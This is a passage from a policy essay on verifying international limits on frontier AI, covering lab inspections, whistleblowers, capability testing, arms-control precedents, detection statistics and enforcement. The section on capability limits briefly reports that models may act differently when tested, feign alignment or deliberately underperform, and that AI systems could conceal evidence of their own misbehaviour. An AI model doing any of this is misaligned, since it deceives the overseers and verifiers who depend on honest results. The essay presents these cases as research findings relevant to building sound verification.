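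Nobody outside OpenAI is publicly known to have had this kind of access during the pause. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had each sent one researcher for a pilot that ended on 11 August, and the four assessors did not sign their agreements until November. Even the pilot would have been of limited use to a rival. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators also had not verified that OpenAI's fixes worked.

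Even a perfect check would have established only that OpenAI did not train certain models for 11 days. Its researchers could have spent those days designing better algorithms, with help from older models. OpenAI paused to repair its security and never offered the pause as proof that it was not racing. But a similar pause under a pacing agreement might slow progress very little unless it covered research as well as training.

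### Whose word a rival would accept

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping a promise. It might confirm to OpenAI, for instance, that Anthropic had waited 14 days before using a new model for research. OpenAI wouldn't see the evidence, so it would have to trust METR's judgement and trust that Anthropic had shown METR everything relevant.

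An assessor that works for several AI companies may get less access to each one as a result. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. The embedded team keeps its work secret even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

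METR's credentials could count against it as a verifier of agreements between governments. Its website lists ties to a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST, California's cybersecurity task force, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. These ties may reassure Western governments, but Beijing could reasonably see METR as close to its rivals. Washington would be unlikely to accept the word of a Chinese institute with equivalent connections.

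METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists those evaluations as having no company involvement. Tests done without the developer can cover only models it has released. For unreleased models, each government would probably insist on sending its own people.

### Would ordinary inspection be enough?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that human inspectors would be enough to verify a slowdown, which therefore need not wait for secure chips. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to the article, most AI companies already record employees'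 screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors could use existing systems.

Inspectors of this kind could check rules that power sensors cannot. Starting with the jobs that use the most compute, they could ask whether each is research into new capabilities. They could also limit how long agents work without supervision, and check whether a dataset trains a model in medical diagnosis or in programming. According to the article, this could be enough for many years of delay, during which the two countries could develop better technology.

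Documents and interviews are especially useful together. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Documents that staff wrote before they expected an inspector are the hardest to fake. To disguise a forbidden project, a company would have to alter messages, code changes and job records without creating contradictions, and get everyone who worked on the project to tell the same story.

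Nobody could read all of this material, so the article suggests letting AI agents search it. Inspection would then depend on those agents. METR's *Updates* warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and it advised companies to treat the tools that record it as critical to security. Starting with the largest jobs also has a drawback, because an experiment on eight chips would be near the bottom of the list.

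The greatest weakness of whole-lab inspection is that a government can run its forbidden project somewhere else. The article relies on chip tracking to find hidden projects, which requires a confident count of the world's chips. Smuggling and Chinese production make that count much harder than the article suggests. Engineers can also carry ideas from an inspected laboratory to a secret one. If the hardware needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a model that once took 10,000 H100s would take the secret laboratory only 440 after three years. Whole-lab inspection could therefore support a slowdown early on, when a violation needs a lot of hardware, but "many years" looks optimistic.

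### Whistleblowers, and states that punish them

Anyone who works in a secret laboratory might reveal it. If 500 people know about a violation and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 92%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it falls to 5%. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and kept its secret for 16 years, so the lower figure is not implausible for a closed state.

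Whistleblower protections are meant to make each insider more likely to report a violation. An agreement could require each country to make it legal to report violations to the inspectors, forbid employers from retaliating, and guarantee interviews without a manager or official present. It could also offer witnesses and their families a home abroad, as the UN could for Iraqi scientists in 2002. California already protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but such a law would not necessarily cover someone who reported only that a company was developing AI too fast.

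Open societies discourage disclosure too. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing with an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an assessor. All three researchers said that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

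In China the obstacles are much greater. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project could be prosecuted for espionage, with no independent court or press to turn to. The government could also tell a company's managers what to say, and employees would know that it might punish their relatives after the inspectors left. Private interviews would help little if employees didn't believe they were private. An American on a classified project would also risk prison for talking, so inspectors should not expect many tips from a secret Pentagon programme.

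The same inspection rights would therefore leave Beijing better informed than Washington. Chinese officials can read about Anthropic's acceleration in the newspapers, but no comparable public assessment of a Chinese laboratory appears to exist. American negotiators might reasonably ask for more inspectors or wider access in China to compensate, which Beijing would probably call discrimination.

### Why capability limits are harder to check than compute limits

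A verifier can notice a run approaching a compute limit because the limit is a number. Checking a limit on capabilities requires a test, which can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model may fail because the tester used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Even if it fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could be about 3%. As calculated above, a developer that can make 100 attempts at a problem would then succeed 95% of the time.

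The parties also have to agree on what the limit means. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, but McCandlish said only that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. If a company and a friendly evaluator need time to settle this, two rival governments might argue about it for years.

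Evaluators need to test a company's best internal model. The systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and the company finished training three of them between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed. The four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* each gave METR their best internal model. They also provided their models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

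A developer can commit to the tested model with a hash, and a verifier can re-run samples of the model's work to confirm that the same model is in use. But the test result applies only to that version. A little further training, a new set of tools or a larger inference budget might push the model over the limit the next day.

Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be able to notice when a test fails because a model is pretending to be aligned. A model that deliberately did badly on a test would make its developer look compliant, and a dishonest developer could train it to do so.

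Verifiers can rely less on tests by examining what a model has done in ordinary use. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal work as well as in experiments. If an agreement limited automated research, records of use might show that agents had designed an experiment, run it and changed the training method without a person making the decisions. That would be strong evidence of a breach, whatever the model scored on a test. The absence of such records would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the developer might have the ability but not have used it yet, or might have used it at a site the inspectors never saw.

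## What inspection gives away

To check a limit on AI research, inspectors might have to read a company's code, messages and job records. If some of those inspectors worked for a rival government, that government could use what they read to speed up its own research. In 1963, Soviet leaders similarly worried that inspectors looking for nuclear tests might notice how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

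### Too little access to reassure, or too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this a trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why treaties are rare, because a state can always prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect. An explanation must also account for why states so often refuse inspection.

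In their model, state A monitors state B, which could secretly arm. Without a deal, A may attack B or start an arms race, and both lose by it. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A lets it have a larger share of whatever they are disputing. Let k be the cost to B of trying to arm for one period, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ the chance that A detects it. As before, δ is the weight of the next period relative to this one. B will not cheat secretly if

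δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the deal saves the two states, and A could offer B all of it as a reward. G is how much better B would do with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. This condition sets a minimum for τ.

Inspections raise τ, but they also show A things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Let W be what A could get from such a conflict while B is open to inspection. A deal also requires

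1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ T

T is the value of everything in dispute over all periods, and the 1 is the current period's share of it. δW is what A could get by turning on B in the next period. The remaining terms are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where N is its payoff if it succeeds and V is its payoff if it fails. If the total exceeds T, no bargain can keep both states in the deal. This caps W, and therefore how much the inspectors may see.

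Suppose δ is 0.9, so T is 10, and each state's payoff from a conflict today would be 4.5. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, and the new weapons would raise B's payoff from conflict to 9. For the deal to work, A must detect about three quarters of attempts, and inspections must not raise A's own payoff from conflict above about 4.7. The deal works if inspectors can detect 80% of attempts while raising that payoff only to 4.6. But if they can detect only half of attempts while keeping it below 4.7, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

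If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, even in a winner-take-all race. But the model assumes that enough access would make detection nearly certain, which might not be true for some limits on AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

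### Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors mainly to protect himself, though American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The agency that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security, so inspectors investigating the programmes would learn how he was protected. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the security agency or similar sites. Koblentz found no evidence for the Iraq Survey Group's explanation that Saddam was trying to make Iran think he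 had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened. This conclusion is harder to accept because inspectors did enter presidential palaces in the months before the invasion.

Britain had a different weakness to hide between the world wars. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would see the promise was worthless. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, so the great powers never agreed on any. They did limit battleships, because these took years to build and any competent spy could see them.

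In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised they would have to admit Soviet inspectors to factories working on stealth technology and radar. The 1987 treaty instead allowed each side to monitor one of the other's factories, and the sensor at Votkinsk, the Soviet factory, did not reveal the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

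These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and in each the governments also had other reasons to distrust a deal. The missile treaty is their best evidence, because the same two rivals failed to agree on broad inspections and then agreed on narrow ones.

### Which technologies allow inspection

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the severity of the trade-off to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they are hard to tell apart, the verifier needs to see more. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, an inspector who looks at one use will learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

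| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

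Nuclear inspections are tolerable because a visitor to a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those of the nuclear industry. Limits on anti-satellite weapons were harder to verify. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked in the late 1970s for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans said they would never use it as a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. By 1984 the Reagan administration was warning that inspections could expose sensitive information about American space systems.

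The classification is partly a judgment, and the history can support more than one explanation. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile limits of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles had also moved into silos by then, while space rockets still stood on launch pads, so the two no longer looked alike. Both changes happened at about the same time.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, and governments won't let a rival inspect code that their other weapons and industries also use. They suggest agreeing on behaviour instead of capabilities, although governments would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class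 of weapons that governments can count and cap, because the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. But inspectors can count chips and factories, so this is a better objection to a ban on military AI than to a cap on training compute.

Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would look different from most civilian work, and that the economy could not depend on a system that did not yet exist. A state could also protect many of its secrets by separating training chips from the chips that run models for its armed forces.

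An AI data centre's place in the table depends on what the parties have agreed. Inspectors can often use power sensors to distinguish training from inference, so a halt on all training would put the data centre in the upper row. A ban on superintelligence might not, because the first dangerous model could come from the same kind of training run as the next commercial one. Integration is high today because companies use the same kinds of chips for research, customers and government work. Moving frontier training to separate sites would reduce integration, but companies could no longer use idle training chips to serve customers.

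### What an AI inspector could learn

Daley warns that a monitor checking a compute limit might learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Inspectors who check declared work or visit laboratories could learn still more.

| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | Re-running declared work requires a copy of the model | Run the model, or train it further without its safeguards |
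| **Training methods** | Code, logs and interviews with staff | Build an equally good model with fewer chips |
| **Military work** | Lists of jobs on shared chips | Find out what the armed forces are preparing |
| **Spare capacity** | Chip inventories and usage records | Judge how quickly the other side could start racing |
| **Targets for sabotage** | Visits to power, cooling and network equipment | Plan an attack for a future crisis |

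A stolen training method could defeat the purpose of the agreement. If the compute needed for a given capability normally halves every eight months, a rival that learns how to halve it gains eight months of progress without breaking any rule.

Some of these secrets are much easier to protect than others. Vaynman (2021) notes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the trade-off can't be avoided when the information that proves compliance is dangerous. A complete register of data centres is also a list of targets, whatever technology the verifier uses, though disclosing large sites may give away little because satellites can already find them. By contrast, a verifier doesn't need a model's weights to confirm that a training run stayed below a cap, so a suitable instrument could keep them hidden.

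### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

If a treaty limited individual warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead, but detailed measurements of its radiation can reveal how it works. Nuclear scientists have spent decades working on instruments to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design.

An information barrier puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer might check whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real weapon component. The computer is the system's weakness, because one built by the host might show green for a fake, and one built by the inspector might secretly store the measurements.

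In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that needs no such computer. The inspector compares each warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine. A bank of detectors counts the neutrons that pass through the object. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every total to the same number.

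Suppose that number is 1,000. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another, the host loads the first detector with 700 and the second with 300. The inspector sees 1,000 on both and learns only that the warheads match. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector will show 1,200.

The host might load the detectors so that a fake warhead would pass. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the genuine warhead. A host that has adjusted one set for a fake has a 50% chance of passing each round and a 3% chance of passing five.

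Researchers at Princeton showed in 2016 that the method could compare small arrangements of metal cubes. In 2018, a group at MIT tested a different method on objects containing uranium. Neither experiment used a real warhead. The inspector also has to be sure that the reference warhead is genuine without looking inside it.

No treaty has adopted information barriers or zero-knowledge methods to confirm warheads. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on information barriers for surplus weapons material from 1996 to 2002, but the governments never put the system into use. Under New START, inspectors counted objects beneath covers and used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Since no treaty has yet limited individual warheads in storage, the lack of adoption is weak evidence about whether the methods would work. The simpler sensor at Votkinsk went into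 service because a signed treaty required it.

### Can AI verification keep secrets better?

Such instruments need what Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The inspected state must be able to limit what an instrument collects and confirm that it has collected nothing else. Human inspectors do badly on this test because they remember what they saw even if the host confiscates their notes.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software in a secure enclave does much better, because both sides can inspect it down to the byte and it need not retain anything except the result. The United States and China could then verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets to each other. The method can also protect the verifier by keeping its tests secret. A test of whether a model can explain how to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that saw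 the questions could train its model to pass.

Harack concedes that today's enclaves might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, and suggests combining cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee for the most sensitive checks. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, would instead rely on FlexHEGs, because a chip that enforces the rules itself doesn't have to reveal the details of its work to anyone. Zero-knowledge proofs would also keep those details private, but they still require too much computation to apply to everything.

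The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed come close to demonstrable control because the operator can check everything the taps send. But the facility that re-runs the work would still have to open the underlying data without leaking it.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that progress in monitoring can reduce the chances of an agreement, because the AI that finds violations in monitoring data can find other secrets in them too. Regular reports of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might reveal how reliable its chips are. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases, or store them until it had better AI to analyse them. Daley describes a loop:

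1. A government fears what its rival might infer from the data, so it provides less.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Officials and politicians in the rival's capital use this doubt to demand more access.
4. More access, together with better analysis, makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the verifier may choose the questions. If it can ask whether a training run exceeded any number of FLOP it chooses, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so ten answers can narrow the range to about a thousandth of the original. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier could ask them.

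Daley proposes to judge monitoring systems by their filterability, meaning whether they can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. Technicians would measure what each system leaks when the verifier repeats its queries and combines the answers with other data. The system would limit how long the verifier could keep the data, and the inspected party could audit records of how the data were handled. According to Daley, recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a state's intelligence services.

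Daley infers the loop from the logic of the trade-off and has no AI agreement to test it on. The opposite happened with the 1987 missile treaty, where narrower inspection made agreement possible. Better analysis also does less harm when a state applies it to its own satellite images, because the other side doesn't have to grant access. Vaynman therefore expected small satellites to make agreements more likely, but AI to make them less likely overall. A government may not know what a rival's AI can infer, and the rival can't reassure it without revealing how good that AI is.

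Assurance technology could remove much of the trade-off for a narrow claim about a known data centre, such as the claim that no training run exceeded a cap. It does less for limits on research, where the best evidence is in the messages and code that companies most want to protect. It also can't be used in a building that a government refuses to open. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal allowed thorough monitoring of Iran's civilian nuclear sites but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives, because that access could have helped the United States choose targets. Washington and Beijing would probably want to exempt their military and intelligence data centres for the same reason, which would leave each of them a place to carry out a forbidden run.

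## How much certainty is enough, and what follows a violation

No inspection system covers every building. Before signing an agreement, a government has to decide how much cheating it could miss and still be safe, and how it would respond to any it found.

### Detecting what matters in time

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to offset the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* recounts that the Reagan administration found this standard too lax, because the Soviet Union might also break rules in ways that brought it no military advantage, and letting that pass would hurt the United States politically. It therefore demanded "effective" verification, which also had to catch smaller violations.

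The two standards were similar in practice. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, defended the INF Treaty in 1988 by promising "not perfect confidence, but high confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without giving some sign of it.

An AI company that exceeds a training cap by 2% breaks the rule but gains hardly any benefit, so missing the violation does little harm. The verifier does need to detect any run large enough to change who is ahead, and to do so before the run ends. Daley remarks that a system gives no warning if it finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

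SIPRI's *Verification* concludes that verification deters significant secret violations but does little to stop a state from stretching a limit slightly or exploiting ambiguous wording. For example, an AI developer might decide that the compute used to generate its training data doesn't count toward a compute cap.

The standard also depends on what the parties want. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads had no verification measures of its own. US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for any, because both countries had already planned the reductions and had no interest in evading them.

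### Opponents can always ask for more

Edward Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* describes verification as a judgment made at the political level. Sensors can reduce the uncertainty, but politicians decide whether what remains is tolerable, and some of them may not want a treaty at all.

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) found that governments agreed on verification when the key people at home and abroad wanted the treaty and thought workable checks would not be too burdensome. Opponents made the real difficulties of verification worse to block a treaty.

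One such difficulty was that a state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley explains that this was physically possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that most favoured a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as enough reason to reject a ban. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) also describes political misuse of technical arguments in the 1982–1990 talks on limiting the size of underground tests. The Reagan administration eventually announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified, so better seismometers would probably not have changed its position.

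*The Politics of Verification* (Gallagher, 2003) argues that the end of the Cold War did not settle how much verification is appropriate. Opponents of an AI agreement could always point to a smaller hidden cluster or a cleverer disguise. Some of them would be right to object, since unverified promises can hide violations, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. Daley suggests testing verification methods against threats that both sides agree on beforehand, to make it harder to invent new objections whenever a deal is close. The testers would disclose their funding and margins of error, and independent groups would repeat the tests.

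### How separate checks combine

Several mediocre checks can make a good one. If the checks are independent and check i detects a violation with probability dᵢ, the chance that at least one detects it is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, chip records 40% and whistleblowers 30%, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 79%.

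The same formula applies to one check repeated over time. A verifier with a 20% chance of finding a violation each month has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, of finding it within six months. That helps only if the breakout time is longer than six months plus the time the verifier needs to confirm the finding and its government needs to act. The table applies the 20% monthly chance to a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that confirmation and response take 60 days.

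| Hidden H100s | Length of the run | Chance of detection before it ends | Chance of detection at least 60 days before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 289 days | 88% | 81% |
| **20,000** | 145 days | 65% | 46% |
| **50,000** | 58 days | 35% | 0% |
| **100,000** | 29 days | 19% | 0% |

A larger cluster is easier to find, so its monthly chance of detection should really be higher. The violator may also need months to collect the chips, which gives the verifier more time to detect the violation. But the last column shows that a quick response can help as much as a better sensor. If the government could respond in 10 days instead of 60, the useful chance of detection for 50,000 chips would rise from zero to about 30%.

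The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a cheater would gain. With the payoffs used earlier, a verifier that finds 20% of violations each month would need about two months to reach that chance in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and about a year when the winner takes nearly everything.

### When checks fail together

These calculations assume that missing a site this month doesn't change the chance of finding it next month, which is often wrong. Suppose half of all hidden sites are impossible to find, while the verifier has a 40% chance each month of finding any of the others. The average chance of finding a site in the first month is still 20%, but the chance of finding it within six months is only 48%, instead of the 74% these calculations would give. If the first inspections find nothing, the site is more likely to be one that inspectors can't find.

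Different checks can also share a weakness. Six independent checks that each detect half of violations together detect 98%. Suppose instead that all six fail in 20% of cases, for example because the work takes place at a secret military site, and that they are independent otherwise. Each still detects half of violations overall, but together they detect only 80%, and adding more checks of the same kind can't raise that figure. Power meters, network taps and re-running declared work all have this weakness, since none can examine chips the verifier doesn't know about.

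A violator can also choose how to cheat, so Baker and colleagues rate a verification system roughly by its weakest part. If inspectors would detect 95% of false labels on declared jobs but only 40% of hidden data centres, a sensible violator will build a hidden data centre, and the system's detection rate is about 40%. Extra money should go to the search for hidden sites, even if it would produce larger improvements elsewhere. The rule does not cover a violator who combines small violations of several kinds, or who finds the safest way to cheat too expensive.

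### What two reviews consider feasible

Baker and colleagues reviewed the available verification methods and interviewed 18 experts. They conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

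The three layers based on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A state could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, though many of these solutions are still only proposals. The solutions cover only activities that use thousands of chips for months. Because violations get easier as chips and algorithms improve, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent them indefinitely. They think it could at least ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities, and have used them for defence, before those capabilities spread.

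The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative roughly estimates that rules on computing in data centres are unverifiable today but could be verified after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, its rating for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies rises only from "no" to "maybe", and its rating for AI-enabled weapons rises from "very limited" to "limited". One workable plan would need simple verification devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with secret calculations.

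These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve rapidly, armed forces use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. The difference in assumptions helps explain why AI Frontiers, which relies on human inspectors and on counting the world's chips with confidence, concludes that a slowdown can be verified now.

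Waiting five years could make violations much harder to find. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a violation that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 55 by then. The parties could start with inspectors and intelligence, but they would have to accept more uncertainty in the years when violations are still large enough to find.

### What the injured party could do

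Even perfect verification would leave the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break the rules, as Carnegie Endowment (2010) argued about nuclear disarmament. During the Cold War, many American critics of arms control expected the United States to detect Soviet violations but do nothing about them, for lack of means or will.

| Response | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
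|---|---|---|
| **Resuming the same work** | Takes away the violator's advantage | Comes too late if the lead is already permanent |
| **Economic sanctions** | Make cheating more expensive over months or years | Too slow to stop a run of a few weeks |
| **Cutting off chips** | Slows the violator's growth | Chips it already has keep working |
| **Shutting down facilities** | Can stop a run immediately | Needs control over the site or its licences |
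| **Force** | Can stop work at a site that the violator won't open | Could start a war |

A threat to resume the same work is the easiest to believe, because the injured party would want to do it anyway and needs nobody's permission. But that party has to be able to restart quickly. After the 1963 test ban, the United States stayed ready to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. An AI company could similarly keep its research teams and training plans ready, though this would also shorten its breakout time and make its rival more nervous.

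Cutting off a country's chip supply works better in a long contest than a short one. If the country's stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, a complete cut-off leaves it with 40% of the chips it would have had by the end of that year. But the cut-off would not stop a 58-day run on chips the country already owned.

The parties also need mild penalties. If the only response is to end the agreement, the injured party may prefer to ignore a small violation, and the violator may then try a larger one. Daley suggests that the parties use extra inspections or suspend access to each other's markets, and that they agree in advance on the consequences of a significant breach.

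### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts all this into the text of a treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks building superintelligence with current methods would likely cause human extinction. The treaty would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries.

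| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| **New training run below 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |
| **New run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| **New run above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Illegal |
| **More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model** | Illegal |
| **More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster** | Legal only in a monitored facility |
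| **Research on more capable general AI or more efficient AI chips** | Monitored or illegal |

The cap is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which took about four times as much compute. The limit on clusters follows from the cap, because 16 H100s would need almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

If one country suspects another, the response escalates in stages:

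1. The accused country must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If that fails, an Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, can gather evidence and order a challenge inspection. The host has 24 hours to open the site, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
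4. Protective actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. They must be a last resort, and outside emergencies countries should try sanctions or the UN Security Council first. The attacker must publicly state its purpose and stop once the danger is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Russia similarly used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and letting any member take protective action if it has credible evidence. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and the member that acted may be able to veto that review too. This procedure could work against a smaller country, but between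 the United States and China the final penalty is an attack by one nuclear power on another, which neither could threaten lightly.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The draft also bases pre-emptive action on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far the right extends beyond that case.

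### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to become dominant through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, so no state should expect to succeed. The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

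The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. But sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. Sabotage is therefore a form of the preventive war in Fearon's model. A state that fears it has reason to hide its project or finish it sooner.

A saboteur also has to know when to act. AI improves gradually, and no single training run clearly marks a bid for dominance. A defender of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence has also worked with vague limits, and that uncertainty about them may make states more careful. States can also spy on AI companies, whose security is often poor. But a government that relied on this spying would lose its best source of information when the companies improved their security, as both they and Washington want.

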